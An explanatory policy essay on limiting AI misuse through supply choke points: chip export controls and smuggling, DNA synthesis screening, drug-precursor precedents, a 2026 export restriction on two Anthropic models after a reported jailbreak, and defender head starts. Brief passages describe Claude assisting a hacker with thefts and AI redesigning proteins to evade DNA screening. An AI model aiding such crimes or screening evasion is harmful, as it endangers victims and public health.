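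Criminals buy these cards in bulk in countries with weak registration rules and carry them to wherever the boxes are. Europol points out that police can intercept this physical supply chain. Controlling phone cards may therefore be a better way to limit fraud than controlling AI chips, although the cards have far more suppliers.

Closing accounts also achieves less when criminals can download a comparable model instead. People who make sexual abuse images of children often run models on their own computers to avoid a company's filters. Police can still pursue the people involved, and in one investigation of a subscription service for such images, they identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests.

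AI reduces the need for skill, but for many criminals it is a cheaper version of a service they could already buy. Other criminals rent out ransomware and stolen passwords, so buyers need less skill. Qilin, a ransomware group, lets its affiliates keep 80% to 85% of each ransom, and access to another group's ransomware costs about $500. A third group, DragonForce, sells analysis of stolen data and customised extortion letters for a fee that can exceed 20% of the ransom. Claude did much the same work for the hacker in the 17 thefts.

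Criminal groups still have difficulty getting paid. Someone has to turn cryptocurrency into cash or withdraw money from a bank, and Europol considers cryptocurrency-to-cash exchange desks a critical service. A better language model doesn't remove the need for these people, and police can arrest them.

Arrests have a mixed record. The LockBit ransomware group tried several times to recover from a 2024 police operation, with limited success, and its activity dwindled after somebody leaked its internal data in May 2025. The Phobos and 8Base groups declined after police arrested four people. Southeast Asia's scam centres have survived better. According to Fortune, a UN analyst told reporters, "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped." After police raided the large compounds, the scammers moved to villas and other small sites, which are harder to find. Fear of arrest still affects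 these groups, which wouldn't otherwise pay for hidden servers or leave a working compound, but it hasn't made most of them give up.

### Biological weapons and laboratory skill

A drug cartel has little reason to start an epidemic that would kill its own customers and members, so the concern about biological attacks is mostly about terrorists and lone attackers. Chan warns that AI could help people without expertise obtain materials, plan laboratory work and design more dangerous pathogens. If the model is already available, such a person needs no more chips than a fraudster does, but they would need more than knowledge to carry out an attack.

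The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and a great deal of money. In the early 1990s it tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts harmed nobody. The cult also made a nerve agent, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, though it may have hoped to kill far more. Its failures show that money and scientific training don't guarantee success. However, the cult had no expert to ask at every step, and a good AI model might now fill that role.

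One experiment has tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of basic virology tasks. Some could use language models, while others had only the internet. About 5% of those with language models and 7% of those without completed the core tasks, so the models made no clear difference to completion, though people who had them did somewhat better on several individual steps. So few people finished in either group that a moderate benefit would have been hard to detect. The trial is good evidence that a lack of hands-on skill was a real obstacle in 2025, but models have improved enormously since then, so it is only weak evidence that this is still true.

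### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many kinds of biological research start with a customer sending a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. A careful company first compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If something looks dangerous, an expert reviews the order and can refuse it. This is the kind of supply control the argument describes, but it applies to a physical material rather than to AI.

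The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that have agreed to screen their orders, has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. This estimate is old, comes from the industry itself, and doesn't measure how well each company screens. An attacker needs only one willing supplier, and the remaining 20% could include several.

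Tests of the screening have been less encouraging than the 80% figure. In a test arranged with the FBI and reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and 36 sent the pieces. Few people have the skills to turn such pieces into a working virus, but the result suggests that screening was then a weak barrier to a buyer who set out to evade it.

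AI also makes screening harder, because it can redesign a harmful protein so that its gene no longer resembles the one in the database. Researchers at Microsoft reported in October 2025 that screening programs missed many such designs. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous.

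Screening DNA orders can't cover every way of obtaining a pathogen either, because laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site, and some already hold samples of dangerous pathogens. In a reply published with Chan's essay, Michael O'Hanlon suggests also screening the people who want access to advanced DNA-making tools. He warns that biological laboratories, like computers, are harder to monitor than nuclear programmes because they don't need large, distinctive buildings.

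### What happened when methamphetamine makers lost their suppliers

The best-measured test of a choke point against traffickers involved methamphetamine, not AI. Illegal laboratories in the United States made the drug from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Methamphetamine is fairly easy to make, but few companies carry out the complex industrial process that produces these ingredients. In 1995 American authorities shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the ingredients for methamphetamine in the country.

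In *The War on Drugs* (2009), the economists Dobkin and Nicosia compared monthly records from before and after the shutdown. They used the price and purity of drugs that undercover officers bought, and data on hospital admissions, treatment and arrests, much of it from California.

| Measure | Change after the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% |
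| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Down 35% |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Down 55% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall |

The price returned to its old level within four months, while purity, admissions and arrests came close to theirs within eighteen months. The price alone overstates the speed of the recovery, because for part of that time buyers were paying the old price for a weaker drug.

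The shutdown was a single event, with no comparison group that kept its suppliers, so other changes in the drug market could have affected the recovery. But so many indicators changed sharply at once that the shutdown almost certainly caused most of the initial fall. Traffickers who ignored the law still ran short when they lost their suppliers.

Smaller restrictions had less effect. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited sales of cold medicines that contained ingredients for methamphetamine, usually by putting them behind the counter and capping how much a customer could buy. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that acted at different times. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about a quarter, but the study found no change in consumption and no rise in the quality-adjusted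 price. This is probably because imports from Mexico rose at about the same time.

Traffickers had gotten around earlier federal laws by switching to close substitutes that the laws didn't cover. A 1988 law regulated the ingredients as bulk powder, so traffickers bought tablets. When Congress restricted some tablets, they turned to cold medicines in blister packs, which remained exempt.

The recent fall in deaths from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, may be a longer-lasting success. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science* in January 2026, reports that US deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs peaked at 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024, the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. Based on US and Canadian government data and Reddit discussions, the researchers suggest that a major shortage contributed to the fall. The University of Maryland's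 announcement of the research (Driscoll 2026, *Study*) says the most likely cause was China's restrictions on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Deaths also fell in Canada, which had very different drug policies.

The cause of the decline is less certain than in 1995. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that officials have also credited addiction treatment, police action against traffickers and naloxone, which reverses overdoses. The researchers say only that the Chinese government's actions may have contributed. Still, the decline has lasted longer than experts expected based on earlier controls on drug ingredients, so traffickers don't always recover within a few months.

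### From drug ingredients to AI models

The 1995 case supports an important part of the argument about AI, that people who ignore the law can still depend on companies that obey it. It also supports the idea that a control works best when a few suppliers provide most of the product. But it is a poor guide to how quickly criminals would recover from losing access to AI, because models, unlike chemicals, don't get used up.

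| Input | What a group has left when suppliers refuse | Likely substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Stocks that soon run out | Exempt products, imports, other recipes |
| Account on a hosted model | Only the answers it has saved | New accounts, other companies, open-weight models |
| Open-weight model | The whole model, for as long as it likes | None needed |
| AI chips | The chips it owns, for several years | Older chips, gaming cards, rented machines |
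| Synthetic DNA | Whatever it has already bought | Suppliers that don't screen, its own machines |

Of the AI inputs, a hosted model is the most like a drug ingredient, because the criminal needs the supplier for every use. If every company that hosts models somehow shut out a fraud group at once, the group would lose access immediately. It could then switch to open-weight models, which would be somewhat worse, but it wouldn't have to wait months for a new supply, as the methamphetamine makers did.

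If everyone stopped publishing open-weight models tomorrow, criminals could still use and copy the ones they had. These might become less useful for hacking as companies fixed the flaws that the models could find, and banks might learn to recognise the frauds. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would stay useful for much longer, because people's vulnerability to disease is harder to fix than a software flaw.

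The drug evidence applies better to DNA and laboratory supplies, which are physical goods that someone has to provide. But traffickers need tonnes of chemicals every month, so a four-month shortage costs them a lot of money. A terrorist might need only a small amount once, and could wait out a shortage or buy from the one company that didn't check.

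## Do choke points work without law?

A choke point seldom stops a sale by itself. Suppliers profit from selling, so someone usually has to make them refuse. ASML was willing to sell one of its EUV machines to a Chinese chipmaker and had an order by 2018. The machine never shipped because the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, let the export licence lapse in 2019. The buyer could not get one elsewhere because ASML had a monopoly.

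A single supplier can weaken a choke point by continuing to sell, as happened with hard drives. Only three companies make them in quantity. In 2020 the United States tightened its restrictions on sales to Huawei, and two of the three stopped selling to it. According to the Commerce Department, the third, Seagate, became Huawei's only source and sold it $1.1 billion worth of drives in about a year. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay a $300 million penalty.

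Companies sometimes turn customers away without a legal order. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, and it says it gave up several hundred million dollars of revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But when a supplier refuses voluntarily, the buyer goes without the product only if every other supplier refuses too, and each supplier that leaves makes the business more attractive to those that stay.

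### Whom does the law bind?

Export controls bind Nvidia, so they don't depend on the Chinese army obeying them. Huang told the Senate that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". Nvidia has little choice, because its headquarters and many of its biggest customers are in the United States. The smuggling cases suggest that the distributors, cloud companies and shipping agents between Nvidia and a forbidden buyer comply less reliably, but many of them have something to lose in a country whose courts will enforce the controls.

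Regulation created much of China's chip shortage, which is a problem for anyone who argues both that AI regulation is pointless because bad actors ignore it and that a shortage of chips holds those actors back. The objection that bad actors ignore rules is sound when a rule applies only to them. A new ban on voice cloning, for example, would do little to stop a cartel that already breaks kidnapping laws. The objection is much weaker when the rule binds a company the misuser depends on. Shutting down the methamphetamine makers' suppliers, for instance, hindered the makers themselves.

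Whether misusers respect the law matters less than whether they still need something from a supplier who must obey it. A Chinese developer that wants 100,000 Blackwell chips needs such a supplier, but a fraud group running an open-weight model on its own computers does not. To keep the model from that group, a law would have had to stop the model's developer from publishing the weights, and for Moonshot or DeepSeek that would have to be a Chinese law.

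### From machines to models

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how US controls now extend well beyond hardware. With each extension, the government is trying to control something easier to copy or use remotely.

The United States accounts for 41% of the value added in the chipmaking machine industry, Europe for 24% and Japan for 24%, so Washington needs its allies to restrict sales. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would push allies to adopt similar rules and stop blacklisted firms from buying through subsidiaries and front companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that allies would have 150 days to align their controls. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

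The AI Overwatch Act would reduce the Commerce Department's discretion over chip exports by barring sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, an arrangement Lawfare compares to congressional oversight of arms sales.

Export law developed to control goods that cross a border, but no goods cross a border when a Chinese engineer logs in to rented computers at a data centre in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the US Commerce Department's authority to this kind of access.

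The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Since then the government has acted through individual orders.

None of these bills was law on 9 December 2026, though three were close.

| Bill | Progress in the House | In the defence bill? |
|---|---|---|
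| AI Overwatch Act | Committee approved it 42–2 in January | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Committee approved it 42–0 in March | Yes |
| MATCH Act | Committee approved it 36–8 in April | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | The House passed it | The AI Overwatch Act has similar language |

Sources differ on how a House committee voted on the Chip Security Act. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The congressional action list, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, records a 42–0 vote, as does American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. As of June, the list showed no vote by the full House.

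The best route into law for the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts is the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The latest version includes language from all three, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The House Rules Committee was due to take it up the next day, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports.

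### The restriction on Anthropic's models

The quickest use of a choke point so far targeted AI models rather than chips. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that two of the company's new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were now subject to export controls. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Scoop*, 2026). The government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic shut the models off the same day it received the letter.

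The order covered every country outside the United States and every foreign national inside it. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported that night that Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

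The government never published the order, so its legal basis is partly a guess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent chip companies such letters about particular Chinese customers, but covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

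Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and that other models shared it. Some observers suspected the government of singling the company out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. The department has not commented, so it is hard to rule out either explanation.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards during the restriction. Lutnick said the government had spent that time making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

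A single letter thus cut off every foreign user of two leading models, including any hackers who had obtained accounts. No chip control has worked nearly as fast. But the letter worked because Anthropic hosted the models and obeyed. It could not have recalled an open-weight model, and hackers could still use other companies' models or Anthropic's older ones.

### Who enforces the rules?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, is small for what it has to do. It has several hundred staff, and Congress gave it about $235 million for 2026, up from $191 million, to cover every controlled product, from machine tools to software. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved servers worth more than ten times that 2026 budget.

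The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require only ten more employees and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031, less than the value of the 72 servers that Malaysian customs intercepted in June. The office also expects the bill to expose "very few" additional people to penalties.

The penalties themselves are severe. Someone who wilfully breaks the controls can get up to 20 years in prison, and a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. Whether this puts a smuggler off depends on the chance of punishment and the profit. Leaving prison aside, suppose a smuggler who gets caught loses the profit and pays the full fine. For each dollar spent on chips, the expected gain is

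(1 − p) × m − 2p

where p is the chance of getting caught and m is the markup. With Epoch AI's central detection rate of a quarter, the smuggler loses about 13 cents per dollar on average at the bottom of Epoch's range for the markup (m = 0.5) and gains 25 cents at the top (m = 1). Tighter controls tend to raise the markup, so they also make smuggling more tempting unless enforcement improves with them.

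This calculation overstates the law's effect, because smugglers can be detected without being punished, as the fugitives in the Super Micro case show. But no estimate includes the people who never tried to smuggle because they feared prison.

American agents can't search a warehouse in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur on their own authority. They need help from local police and customs officers, whose governments profit from the data-centre trade. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, and its customs officers have seized some of these chips.

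### How a choke point reopens

A government that controls a choke point can choose to reopen it, as the United States did when it decided to let China buy the H200, though the chip itself had not changed. Threats from abroad can also lead a government to loosen its controls, as when the United States shelved its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

Suppliers lobby for such changes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Biotech, Investments Are on Track to Face New US Curbs* (2025), the December 2025 defence bill left out a provision that would have made chip companies serve American customers first. Nvidia had strongly opposed it. At the December 2026 hearing, Jim Banks, the senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight that earlier bill. Huang said he did not recall the remark Banks was asking about.

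The current bills have also been weakened somewhat in Congress. According to a July report on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), negotiators cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. They also replaced an outright ban on ASML's servicing of restricted tools in China with a licence requirement. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three bills.

Lobbying has its limits, though. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, first backed the bills on 3 December, the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In a survey cited by IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced chips to China and 36% opposed them. A statute would also be harder to reverse than a department's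 rule, at least until the 18 months run out.

### Can a chip prove where it is?

Export controls by themselves give officials no way to find a chip once it has left the factory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and notice when it moves through a third country. The Chip Security Act is meant to fill that gap.

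One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so

greatest possible distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds proves much less, because the chip might be in southern China or in Singapore on a slow network. The test can therefore rule out China but can't prove that a chip is there. It also depends on the chip's cryptographic key staying inside the chip, because otherwise a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in its place.

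On 30 November, Faisal reports, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, so that the American government can audit where their processors are. The requirement is contractual, though Nvidia announced it while Congress was preparing to legislate. The industry had opposed mandatory tracking, but Nvidia had privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it was technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America.

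The software would probably catch careless diversion early. If 1,000 servers stop reporting a month after delivery, someone can ask why. But a missing signal doesn't show where the servers went, and by then they may be in China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that location checks would come to Blackwell chips first, because older generations have weaker ways to verify a chip's identity. The checks also can't retrieve chips that have already been smuggled, and a chip that is in Malaysia passes no matter who is renting it.

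The Chip Security Act may not require location checks. The version that the House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits". The department would have a year to impose one. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners will have time to prepare unless inspectors arrive at random or at short notice, as nuclear inspectors can. The dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case suggest that this weakness is real.

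More ambitious designs would put a meter or a lock inside the chip. In one proposal, 10,000 small security blocks would each control part of the chip and stop it from working without a valid licence. With fewer than 40,000 transistors each, they would take up at most half a percent of an H100. But nobody has built a working version. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for the chips to spread. If work had started in early 2026, the rollout would finish between late 2031 and 2034, and by then China may be making far more chips of its own.

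### Who is renting the chips?

Customer checks cover what a location test misses. A cloud company can ask who owns a customer's business and what the customer wants the chips for, as banks do before opening an account. It already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. In cooperative tests, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but no one has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

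Customers can also split their orders. If a developer spread a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's (2.8 million chip-hours) evenly over ten cloud companies, each would see 280,000 hours, and they would discover the total only if they compared records. A 2023 American executive order called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Customer checks are harder to apply to small users. A check starting at 100,000 chips would affect a few very large customers, but one starting at 16 chips, enough to run Kimi K3, would affect universities, hospitals and start-ups. A fraudster could still buy gaming cards in a shop. Customer checks are therefore better suited to controlling large training runs than to stopping people from running a finished model.

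### What do the controls cost?

China will provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Lost sales mean less money for research, although Nvidia has plenty of other buyers for now. Smaller suppliers are less able to absorb the loss. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act's information requirements to cost less than $214 million a year for companies that don't need a licence. That figure is the threshold for a major burden under federal law.

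Tracking also gives buyers a reason to distrust American chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shut-off features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. Even friendly governments may not want the US government to have a list of every processor in their data centres, or the power to switch them off.

Some checks on chips reduce privacy much more than others. An inspector who knows which country a chip is in learns almost nothing about its user. Customer checks reveal identities, and monitoring workloads can reveal what people are doing. It makes sense to start with location and save the more intrusive checks for very large customers, who are few and could do the most with the chips.

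The June restriction hurt legitimate users most directly. They all lost access to Fable and Mythos because one company had reported a way around the safeguards. The added safeguards may have been worth that loss, but the government has published nothing that would let outsiders judge.

### When the law reaches the misuser

Some people who might misuse AI obey the law, or at least fear it. A bank employee tempted to clone a customer's voice has a job to lose, a known address and a good chance of getting caught. Such people may be at least as common as cartel members, and they can all get the technology, so law and conscience have to be the main restraints on them.

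Treaties have also constrained some dictatorships, although McBride and Thierer claim that AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal nations. China and Russia joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria also joined but kept using chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it.

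Inspection seems to make a difference, and an AI treaty would need it. Ansari finds that the tools such a treaty would need most, including meters on chips and proof of what a developer has trained, are the least developed. He argues that the tools needn't be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, which is roughly how nuclear verification works. McBride and Thierer have a strong case about a treaty signed today, but the evidence doesn't support their "never".

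Law matters most for governments that already have the chips. Chips are plentiful in the United States, so scarcity won't stop an American government from watching its own citizens, but courts and legislatures might. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history. A British court found in 2020 that a Welsh police force had used face recognition unlawfully, and the European Union now bans police from using it live in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats. These limits hold only where officials obey judges, so a court victory like that of the Yangs, the farming family in Jiangsu, may not be enough.

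## What can a temporary delay achieve?

Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability is useful only if defenders use the time. Chip controls, secrecy about model weights and staged releases can all provide a delay. In computer security, where there is now evidence, large companies have used a delay fairly well in 2026, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software have struggled. In biology, defenders would probably need much longer.

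### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner thinks they should concentrate on preparing rather than try to contain the ability indefinitely.

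Toner argues that AI at any fixed level of danger gets cheaper to build every year. She compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. She therefore considers chip controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting how many countries or companies can build the largest clusters.

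A government can gain time to prepare by postponing a new model's wide availability, for example by persuading developers to wait before releasing its weights. It can also start preparing sooner if it has better forecasts of what models will be able to do. Toner judged in 2025 that companies' tests already gave clear warning that AI would help novices make known pathogens, so the time to prepare had begun.

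She presents this as an alternative to the nonproliferation plan of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to secure chips, weights and hosted models against terrorists. But Hendrycks and colleagues also say that nonproliferation isn't a permanent solution, and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The two sides disagree more about how far defences can be trusted. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and against old infrastructure, such as water plants whose software is hard to update. If they're right, a government could use its time well and still be vulnerable when the delay ends.

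Toner admits that her approach might fail, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years. The buffer is also short, because open-weight models are now only about four to seven months behind the best hosted ones in hacking. A city could hardly order new equipment for a water plant in that time, let alone install it.

### Building defences without controlling the model

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for choosing defences, which divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Chip controls and limits on releasing models affect the first two stages, while adaptation addresses the other three.

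Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign government. There are three kinds of response.

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and governments can make punishment more likely.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails, and require a second employee to approve access to the designs.
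- **Remedy** limits the damage after a theft. The company can keep false designs among the real ones, and the government can discourage engineers from helping the buyer make sense of them.

These responses need regular revision as AI improves. Bernardi and colleagues recommend a repeating cycle of forecasting risks, choosing responses, and implementing them while measuring whether they work. The arms manufacturer could send its staff fake emails written by the newest model, count how many people fall for them, change its training or access rules, and repeat the test. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle "resilience".

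Most of these defences work no matter how the attacker got the model. A second approval protects the designs from a cartel with an open-weight model as well as from a state with smuggled chips. The difficulty is adopting them quickly. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue more forcefully for resilience in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single choke point. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more.

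Their main precedent is the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites and self-copying programs caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and paying outsiders to report flaws. Governments didn't respond by restricting computers. Some of the automatic testing tools could find flaws on a scale no human could match. They were free to everyone, including criminals, but became mainly defensive because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

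Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject all controls. They give three signs that a government's intervention is "extraordinary" and needs a stronger justification:

- It restricts an activity because of harms that people expect but haven't yet seen.
- It burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law.

They consider chip controls modest by this standard, since countries often restrict sensitive exports. The American order that shut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 looks extraordinary on all three counts. It was meant to prevent future misuse, it cut off every foreign user, and the government imposed it through an unpublished letter.

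Critics of nonproliferation also fear it would become steadily stricter. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, a government might have to restrict open-weight models, then require a licence for every release, and perhaps limit where researchers can work. The United States tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some of it. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

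The weakest part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case is how governments would build resilience. They concede that it requires many agencies, companies and local authorities to act together, that the US government is bad at this, and that its efforts so far have been disappointing. One department can restrict exports by itself, but protecting schools, hospitals and power grids takes money and years of work by thousands of organisations. That is a reason both to start early and to value a delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help for a short time.

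### How nuclear controls worked

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, and that AI has no equivalent. The claim about AI is too strong for training, since building leading models takes a huge number of chips and only one company makes the machines for printing the best ones. It better describes finished models, which anyone with the weights can copy. Toner's analogy of a shrinking amount of uranium accounts for both the bottleneck in training and the ease of copying.

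Supply controls probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Supply controls are only part of the reason, because many countries decided against building a bomb due to alliances, treaties or a lack of interest.

The effect of export controls is easier to see in Pakistan. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main nuclear exporters agreed to restrict their sales. In 1978 France, under American pressure, backed out of a deal to build a plant in Pakistan that could have extracted plutonium.

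Pakistan got round this by enriching uranium instead. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had worked for a Dutch company involved in enrichment and brought home designs for enrichment centrifuges and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistani agents bought many of these parts in Europe. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998, though it could probably have built one years earlier. Controls had closed one route to the bomb and slowed the other, but they hadn't stopped Pakistan from building it.

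Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Like today's chip smugglers, it used front companies and shipped goods through third countries, and some of its parts came from a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched, and two months later Libya agreed to give up its weapons programme. Libya had been buying from the network for years but still had no working enrichment plant.

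Inspectors could find what export officials missed, as long as they could look in the right places. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors into the sites it declared, while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Inspectors discovered how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then developed a stronger, voluntary inspection agreement. In 1992, inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. But they had no power to stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

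Libya's failure is a limited guide to AI, because someone who bought centrifuge designs and parts still had to build a plant, make it run and turn the uranium into a weapon, and each step could take years. Someone who obtains a model's weights already has a finished product. Supply controls can therefore delay a state trying to build its own AI industry by years, but a group that only wants to run a model by much less.

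### Can defenders patch faster than attackers catch up?

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its new model with strong hacking skills. The aim was to let defenders repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the first partners had a head start of only four or five months.

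Whether a head start helps depends on who else has to wait. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a substitute. An intelligence agency might steal the weights or distil the model, but a small hospital can't, so withholding may delay the hospital more than the agency.

In Commey's model, early access gives defenders a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders take an average of 1/μ years, attackers take an average of 1/λ years, and the public release comes after τ years. If each side is equally likely to finish at any moment until it does, the chance that defenders finish in time is

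μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table shows this chance if attackers take six months on average, roughly the lag between hosted and open-weight models in hacking.

| Defenders' average time | Public release after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 52% | 63% | 67% |
| 12 months | 18% | 26% | 32% |

Fast defenders do better with a three-month delay than slow defenders do with a one-year delay. Even if the developer never released the model, slow defenders would have only a one-in-three chance of being ready before attackers found a substitute. Judging by these numbers, which are illustrative, helping defenders work faster can achieve more than withholding a model for longer.

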